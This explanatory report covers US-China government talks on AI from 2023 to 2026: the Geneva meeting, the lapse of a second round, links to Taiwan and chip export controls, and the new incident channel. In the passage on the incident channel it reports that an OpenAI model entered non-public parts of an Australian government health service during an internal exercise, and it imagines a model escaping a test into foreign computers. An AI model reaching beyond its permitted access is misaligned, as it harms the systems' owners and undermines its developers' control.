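# US-China talks on AI and the risk that Beijing suspends them over Taiwan, chip export controls or other disputes

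## The talks, the disputes and the idea of linkage

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have held official talks on AI since May 2024. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A day later, China's commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The presidents still met, and Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and told the US side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.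 relations* (2026).

Beijing has more than once broken off other talks with Washington because of Taiwan, and it might do the same to the AI talks.

### Why the two governments talk about AI

US officials most readily justify the talks by citing the risk that third parties will misuse AI. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in trade talks with China, told CNBC that the two countries would discuss how "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces the interview. Officials worry that a small group could use a capable model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington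 think tank Brookings, that the Chinese experts also raise the biological risk.

AI systems can also do damage that nobody planned. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, put reliability failures on their short list of subjects for the talks, beside cyber threats and weapons-related misuse. In September 2026 the presidents agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents, though it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

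Bessent said after Shenzhen that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi said more vaguely that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning the military.

Each side could also misread the other's systems. If a drone under software control turns towards a foreign warship, the ship's captain has very little time to decide whether this is an attack or a fault, and cannot inspect the software to find out. The drone's own commanders may not know either. Edelman calls the worst case "sleepwalking" into a conflict. Peacetime talks are one way for each military to learn what the other's systems do and who is responsible for them.

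The two countries have little trust in each other, though none of this requires it. Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while they were competing. Semafor found opinion in Congress divided, though not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican senator, wanted a dialogue about parameters, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected theft of intellectual property. In China, Fudan University (2026) was more optimistic after the May summit, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

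### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official talks, or Track 1, are meetings between serving officials who speak for their governments. Only these talks can produce a commitment, such as the incident line, or change what a ministry or an army does the next day. But the officials mostly stick to agreed positions, and because meeting is itself a political signal, a government can show anger by refusing to meet.

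Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials and company experts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, including through periods of high tension. Edelman argues that participants can try out ideas while the governments keep "total deniability", and that they have time for long studies that serving officials do not. He also acknowledges that the participants are not the government, and that the governments can walk away from anything they come up with. A Track 2 group could draft a sensible rule for reporting an AI accident, but it could not report one on a government's behalf. Edelman is describing his own project, and outsiders cannot easily check how much of its work reached either government.

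Semi-official talks, known as Track 1.5, fall between the two. Serving officials join the private experts but attend in a personal capacity. They can hear arguments directly and report them to their ministries without their government having taken a position, and nothing said there binds anyone. Officials normally need permission to attend, so a government can deprive a Track 1.5 meeting of its value by refusing permission.

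### Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China has never governed it but claims it as Chinese territory, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Beijing places Taiwan first among its "core interests", the matters on which it says it will not compromise. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi warned that the two powers could come into conflict if they mishandled the issue, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*. The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan.

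US policy on Taiwan rests on two competing commitments. Since 1979 Washington has recognised the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China, and it "acknowledges", without endorsing, the position that Taiwan is part of China. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed the same year, the United States is to make available the arms that Taiwan needs to "maintain a sufficient self-defense capability", and the president and Congress are to judge the amount solely by Taiwan's needs. In a 1982 joint communiqué with Beijing, Washington said it intended to reduce its arms sales gradually. Beijing treats that as a promise that every new sale breaks, but Washington has always tied the reduction to a peaceful approach by China.

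US arms sales to Taiwan continue because the Taiwan Relations Act has no end date, equipment wears out, and China's growing forces raise the estimate of what Taiwan needs. Large sales require formal notice to Congress, which makes their date and value public, and Beijing has to decide how to react to each one. A president can delay a package until after a summit, but some in Washington think even that goes too far. Ahead of Xi's visit in September 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urged Trump to make clear that arms sales would follow Taiwan's security requirements and US law and would not serve as "bargaining leverage".

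### Chip export controls

Training and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has banned or required a licence for supplying China with advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It has tightened the rules several times, and the November 2026 rule extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. That month, the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry.

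US officials defend the controls as a way to keep the technology from military and other hostile uses, and also as a way to stay ahead of China in AI. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, refers to technologies "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the new rule as a help in protecting "America's lead in the AI race". From that second reason, a Chinese official can conclude that the controls are meant to slow China's AI industry.

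New export controls recur much as arms sales do, but for a different reason. Buyers find a way around a rule, such as renting chips in Malaysia instead of importing them, and Washington writes another. Congress also pushes for new controls. By November 2026, the House had passed a bill on remote access, and senators had proposed tracking chips after sale and letting Congress review licences.

Beijing objects to chip export controls in terms close to those it uses for Taiwan. The commerce ministry invoked "national sovereignty, security and development interests" when it threatened countermeasures. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, he listed four "red lines", with Taiwan first and China's right to development among them. But a right to development is much less specific than a claim to an island, and Beijing has bargained over chips, which it says it will never do over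 Taiwan.

### Linkage

Linkage means that one side makes progress or contact on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on a different issue. The word came into common use under President Richard Nixon, whose administration told the Soviet Union in 1969 that progress on arms control would depend on its behaviour over Vietnam and the Middle East. Chinese leaders have been open about thinking this way. In 2021 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told John Kerry, the US climate envoy, that climate cooperation could not stay an oasis for long if the wider relationship was a desert.

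Geopolitechs reads China's approach to the 2024 AI talks as similar to its earlier approach to climate, treating them partly as a technical discussion and partly as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship. If that reading is right, the talks' diplomatic role makes them an obvious thing to suspend when relations worsen. The reading is one analyst's inference, drawn mainly from which Chinese ministry led the delegation.

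Washington links issues too. On the day of the November 2026 chip rule, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in order to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the US held back on chip controls to protect the rest of the relationship.

Chip export controls are more closely related to the AI talks than Taiwan is. An arms sale has no bearing on whether a model is safe to release. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, but Beijing objects to the arms sales on grounds of sovereignty, so halting AI talks over missiles for Taiwan would be the plainest form of linkage. Beijing sees chip controls, however, as directly related to AI. They are a US policy aimed at Chinese AI, and the Chinese delegation protested about them at the 2024 talks. MacCarthy and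 Schonander advise both governments to leave export controls out of the talks and discuss only shared technical risks. This would make meetings calmer, but it would require China to set aside the AI issue on which it has the strongest grievance.

The setting also makes the AI talks harder to separate from the disputes. The first AI dialogue of 2026 took place within the economic and trade consultation mechanism, the trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Eight weeks later, the same ministry threatened countermeasures over chips.

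### Four ways for talks to stop

News reports tend to use "suspended", "stalled" and "cancelled" as if they meant the same thing. They describe quite different events:

- A suspension is an announced halt to a channel, with a stated reason and no date for resuming. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and gave House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as the reason.
- In a lapse, a channel stops meeting without either side announcing that it has ended. The official AI talks that opened in Geneva in 2024 never had a second round.
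- A government can also refuse to fix a date while leaving the principle of a meeting alone. In the spring of 2023 Beijing put off agreeing to a new date for a visit by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who had postponed his February trip when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States; he went in June.
- A cancelled meeting costs the two sides that meeting and leaves the channel standing. China called off a round of trade talks in Washington in September 2018 after new US tariffs, and the negotiators were meeting again within months.

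A government that suspends talks gives a reason, so the other side knows what the protest is about and can guess what might end it. When talks lapse, neither government has to explain why, and outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether one side refused to meet or both lost interest. Judging the risk by counting announced suspensions would therefore miss the Geneva talks, which lapsed.

### The AI talks, November 2023 to November 2026

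The next official talks on AI came twenty-eight months after the Geneva meeting, when Bessent and He met in New York (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the source for the results of the Washington summit a few days later. The table includes summits at which the presidents agreed on something about AI.

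| Date | Place | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agree to start government talks on AI | White House statement |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | First official AI talks; no joint statement | Geopolitechs |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Geopolitechs |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to launch a government dialogue on AI; China announces it on 19 May | Fudan University, Geopolitechs |
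| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He discuss AI alongside trade | The Korea Times |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and on a channel for AI incidents | Xinhua |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AsiaOne |

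## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the second round that never met

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, but they settled very little about the talks themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance were unclear. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems. Beijing was vaguer, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported only that the two governments would hold them.

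Unofficial talks had prepared officials to take up AI. One participant told DefenseScoop (2024) that without these talks AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results, because officials on both sides had to get comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This may overstate the talks' importance, since participants have some reason to think well of them.

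### Who went to Geneva

The officials met six months later, on 14 May 2024, for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine people on each side (The Japan Times, 2024).

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra ran technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from both institutions and the Commerce Department. Before the talks, the White House said the two governments would discuss how they understood the risks of advanced AI and what they were doing about them.

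Yang Tao, then head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. His department handles relations with the United States. A Chinese analyst pointed out in Geopolitechs soon afterwards that the ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. The science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office also sent representatives.

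Neither government listed any defence officials in its delegation, although both sides spoke of wanting to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer.

### Two accounts of one meeting

Each government published its own summary, or readout, instead of a joint statement. The White House released the American one as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese one on its WeChat account, and Geopolitechs translated it.

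| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry, translated by Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professionally, and constructively" |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| International rules | Keep building "global consensus" | The United Nations should lead in forming a framework and standards |
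| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure" |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in 2023 |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. Neither mentioned a date for another meeting.

The translation has "other issues of mutual concern", but the Chinese text is closer to "other issues of concern to each side". Under the Chinese wording, each delegation could raise its own grievances without the other agreeing that they were a shared concern, and both delegations raised some.

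Both complaints were also vague. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The analyst at Geopolitechs took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the Americans had raised it partly for American voters in an election year. The Chinese side did not mention chips by name. But Biden had ordered limits on American investment in China's AI industry in August 2023, and Washington had widened its chip controls that October. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats it as obvious that the protest was about export controls.

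### How chip controls came up at the first meeting

Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

American writers mostly blame the choice of delegates. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the US side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* reports that Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, said Beijing limited what the talks could achieve by sending its foreign ministry instead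 of a technical agency. MacCarthy and Schonander also call the meeting a mismatch.

China sent officials from its science and industry ministries and from the agency that regulates AI services, so its delegation probably had technical knowledge. But diplomats were in charge, a separate problem that sending more engineers would not have solved.

The American delegation was more closely connected to the chip dispute than these accounts suggest. Chhabra's office had worked on the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, he argued that the White House needs people who think every day about "the technology war that China is fighting against us". He also said the Biden administration took the measures it thought necessary while keeping a diplomatic channel open to explain them. On that view, talks are for explaining the controls, not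 bargaining over them. Singer reports that in 2024 Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety commitments. But Chhabra attended with Commerce officials, so the talks gave Chinese diplomats a very good opportunity to protest about chips.

The two sides also had different aims. The Americans wanted to know whether China took extreme risks seriously. According to a Carnegie fellow quoted in Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week*, Beijing wanted to strengthen its reputation as "a responsible power", which it could do largely by attending.

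Chinese officials had a further reason to resist the American agenda. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In this case, Washington was already restricting the chips on which companies train advanced models, and it now wanted China to discuss how dangerous those models could be. A Chinese official who agreed that the models were extremely dangerous would have given Washington an argument for the restrictions.

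Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The analyst at Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still counted it a success, given how tense relations were. The analyst also expected a second round.

### The August promise and the Lima statement

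A second round seemed likely three months later, when Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange another meeting of the AI dialogue. The translation has "timely", though the Chinese phrase is more usually translated as "at an appropriate time", and neither version gives a date.

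Six weeks before the August meeting, Beijing had halted talks on nuclear arms control in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. At the meeting, Wang told Sullivan that the United States should stop arming Taiwan and stop its "economic and technological suppression of China". Sullivan said that Washington would continue to protect its advanced technology. Beijing was therefore willing to promise more AI talks during disputes over Taiwan and technology, even while it was refusing to hold arms control talks because of Taiwan.

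The White House said in its own readout that the two men had discussed "progress and next steps" on several subjects, including AI safety, but it did not mention a second round. China, supposedly the reluctant side, was therefore the one that made the promise public. American officials may have preferred not to announce a meeting without a date.

The promise was probably more than a courtesy, since the two sides kept another commitment recorded in the same sentence of the Chinese readout. They had agreed to arrange a video call between military theatre commanders, the officers who run each country's forces in a region, and they held it on 10 September, less than two weeks later. The AI meeting never took place.

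The two governments produced a single sentence. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) ranks this as the most significant advance to come out of the talks.

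Agreeing on the statement took more than a year. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan called it "the lowest of low hanging fruit". In his own article, he gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would be departing from Russia's position by agreeing to it.

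The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the early-warning systems and planning software a president might rely on when making that decision. In May 2026, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, still recommended that experts from both governments work out what the commitment means in practice. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country's policy depended on the other's, and that the governments negotiated only over when and where to announce something each already thought sensible.

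Even so, the presidents reached the agreement without a second round of AI talks, which may have made one seem less urgent. In the AI passage of its Lima readout, the White House described the earlier talks as a "candid and constructive dialogue" and set no date for another round.

### Why no second round met

No official reason is on record, so the explanations come from participants and analysts. Most of the participants who have spoken publicly are American.

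Sullivan's evidence points partly to Chinese reluctance. He believes that Xi and Wang accepted the case for cooperation in principle, but that "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours". He says Chinese leaders were less convinced that AI would soon match people at any intellectual task, so they found talk of losing control of it abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested or as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. If he is right, some of the reluctance was a bargaining position. Neither version fits easily with Beijing's decision to publicise a second round in August, and reluctance explains the slow pace of the talks better than it explains why that round never took place.

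Disagreement about the agenda clearly hurt the first meeting, and the Chinese account is almost the reverse of the American one. Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing has "consistently called for substantive technical engagement rather than politicized discussions". That is hard to reconcile with what the four people who attended remember. Xiao concedes that, as of September 2026, Beijing had not published a clear agenda of its own. Xiao also asks Washington to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which would make chip controls a condition of the talks even if nobody discussed them there. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, objects to the American agenda on other grounds. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment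 frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

Kimmel's survey in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests there was little common ground. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China to rate twelve possible topics. They gave only two better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial talks and AI safety work were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was tiny, and Kimmel, a former diplomat, drew it largely from professional contacts.

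Still, the chip dispute was unresolved when Wang agreed to another meeting, and it did not prevent the Lima statement. It made a second round less attractive to both sides but did not rule one out.

The US election also left little time, coming less than ten weeks after the August promise, and Beijing had reason to wonder whether an agreement with Biden's officials would outlast them. Even in May, the analyst at Geopolitechs had written that the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence in American plans to regulate AI, partly because Biden's executive order on AI might not survive the election. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Xi did agree to the Lima statement eleven days after the election, when Biden had two months left in office, but that was a one-sentence statement, and a series of meetings would have needed the next administration to continue it. The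 election is a plausible explanation for the autumn of 2024, but the evidence is circumstantial, and it cannot account for what happened once the new administration was in place.

The best-supported explanation for the lack of a second round in 2025 is that the Trump administration was not interested. Sullivan says that during the transition he told Trump's team "they should really pick up that dialogue", and found their view of AI "far more laissez-faire". He is not a neutral source, but Geopolitechs, writing from a Chinese point of view, also describes the new administration as lukewarm. It says that dealings between the two countries over AI came to focus on chips and computing power instead.

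The most telling evidence is from Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea in October 2025. According to the CNAS article that Remler co-wrote, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed. Raising a subject in general terms takes little commitment, so this does not prove that Beijing was eager, but it does make it hard to argue that Beijing was the one refusing to meet. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. The White House's attitude changed that spring, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find weaknesses in software.

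The lapse probably had different causes at different times. Until January 2025, the two governments had an awkward agenda and little time, and they never set a date for the second round they had promised. For the next sixteen months, Washington mostly let the subject drop. Taiwan does not appear as a cause in any of these accounts, and the longest interruption in the official AI talks so far does not seem to have been a Chinese protest over Taiwan or anything else.

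### What a lapse spares both governments

In May 2024, RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Trump's officials did not need to, because they could avoid a second round without explanation by not proposing a date. Suspending the talks would have meant explaining to Congress, allies and Beijing why the United States no longer wanted to discuss AI risks with the only other country at the frontier. Beijing was just as comfortable with the delay, because it had promised a meeting at an appropriate time and could wait indefinitely without breaking its word.

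In 2025 neither side had named a condition for a second round, so neither could offer a concession to get one. No one in particular was responsible for restarting the talks, either. By that September Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic. Sullivan went to Harvard and Remler to CNAS. A suspended channel may lose its people too, but each government is on record as having stopped the talks, and reporters and legislators can ask when they will resume.

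Once both governments want to talk again, a lapse is easier to reverse than a formal suspension. Neither Trump nor Xi had to withdraw a protest, claim a concession or revive the old arrangement before agreeing to new talks in May 2026. Bessent led the US preparations, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, took part for Beijing, according to The Decoder. Neither the US Treasury nor the Chinese finance ministry had been listed among the delegations at Geneva.

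## The AI channels set up in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would open a dialogue on AI, and economic officials then took charge of the talks. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue on 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, while American officials spoke of it only in interviews. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put AI among the technology issues that the two sides had discussed "lightly". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, said the new channels had "uncertain promise". Fudan University was more hopeful, saying the summit had helped move AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The first meeting took place four months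 later, at a round of trade talks.

### The first dialogue, in New York

On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for the eighth round of the economic and trade consultations, the last before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent had said a few days earlier that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

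At the meeting he proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Chinese officials revealed much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, after covering the trade talks, and leaves out the alert system. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman called the meeting the two sides' first AI dialogue and described it as part of the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

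When the spokesman called it the first, he may have meant only the first within the trade talks. But he did not present it as the second round that Beijing had promised in August 2024. The officials also differed from those at Geneva, where diplomats had led China's delegation.

### What the Washington summit added

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House released a fact sheet late that night, and the Chinese government published its own list of results on 26 September.

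The main points are the same in both documents. The governments would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, hold the next exchange within about two months, and have a separate channel for incidents. Beijing had therefore accepted Bessent's proposal within a week, at least in principle.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the White House and Chinese texts, whose wording differs in ways that mattered later. According to the White House, the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed "on the establishment" of a dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American wording.

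It is unclear from Chinese statements whether the AI dialogue is part of the trade mechanism. The commerce ministry placed it there, but two days later the foreign ministry listed the two separately. The fifth of the foreign ministry's eight results covers the trade mechanism, including tariff cuts and the extension of the trade truce, and the seventh is the AI dialogue.

The foreign ministry did so again on 28 September. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's new phrase for relations as a whole. He did not mention trade. The two ministries may simply have been describing the parts they handle, but it was unclear whether the New York meeting was a one-off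 or trade officials would keep running the AI talks.

Asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also wanted to limit the talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments could accept a narrow dialogue, because China wanted global rules made at the UN and the US wanted none at all.

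### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

The White House called the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had complained on social media that he disliked the word "AI". The Chinese list uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention an agreement on the name. Chinese officials kept saying "AI" afterwards, including in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November.

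The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the two names probably cover the same technology. Researchers usually use the word for a system far more capable than any person, and by that definition a channel for "SI incidents" would exclude almost everything that has gone wrong with AI so far. It matters more that the White House announced something Xi had supposedly agreed to and Beijing did not repeat it, as also happened in November over a more serious matter.

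### The AI incident channel

Very little about the incident channel is public, and there is no published definition of an incident. According to Stan, Bessent's proposal in New York covered incidents that count as national security threats. The White House fact sheet uses only the term "SI incidents". In November Bessent said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

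These descriptions would not always lead to the same decision. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident involved an American model and was arguably serious, since the model entered a foreign government's system, but it did not obviously threaten the national security of the United States or China. An American official relying only on the public texts could not tell whether to alert Beijing.

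Nobody has said who would staff the channel. The Treasury proposed it but does not supervise AI developers or command any forces. An alert about a cyberattack would be most useful to the agencies that defend networks, and an alert about a drone to a military command. On the Chinese side, the trade team under He would have the same difficulty. Berkowitz noted that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But private companies build and run most advanced models, so officials at either end would first have to learn about an incident from a company.

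The governments have not said publicly what should happen after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two sides lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. If Washington reported that an American model had escaped from a test and entered computers in China, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, and whether to ask for technical details that would also show how to attack the model. A channel alone would not settle either question, and Chinese officials have sometimes left calls on older military crisis lines unanswered.

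The channel does not seem to be working yet. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing it as something the countries were setting up, and neither government appears to have announced its opening since. This may not mean much after ten weeks. The Board of Trade, which came from the same summit, also took time. The White House described it as already operating in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but China's commerce ministry dates its inaugural meeting to 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

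Separately, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". China's foreign ministry recorded this agreement outside its eight numbered results. Neither government has said whether an incident involving a military AI system would go through the AI channel, the military channel or both.

### Bessent's agenda for November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text that day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the sides to compare their approaches to "evaluating and testing advanced models before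 their release" and to keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In pre-release testing, a developer or an outside evaluator checks whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. Bessent proposed only to exchange testing practices, so neither country would have to test its models in a particular way, share its results or hold back a model that did badly. This made the proposal easier to reconcile with Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

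Even an exchange of methods could be awkward, because if American officials explain exactly how they test a model's ability to attack networks, they also reveal which abilities worry them and perhaps how to develop them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could slow even that.

Beijing has not publicly accepted this agenda. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese summary from September does not list pre-release testing or human authority over consequential decisions. Shi and Liu (2026) covered the speech for Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They included the shared risks and the misunderstandings but omitted the testing, the alert channel and Bessent's warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about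 the differences between the countries. They also wrote that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, although seven weeks earlier the White House had described it as established.

### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, but the Chinese account records no new agreement on AI.

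The American claim of an agreement came from Bessent, who said on CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and a little later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

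Unlike a rule about any military decision, a rule about major operations would not cover a single drone choosing a target or software that automatically shoots down an incoming missile. It would mostly forbid letting software start a large attack by itself, which no army is known to want. The word "involved" is also weak, because a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision.

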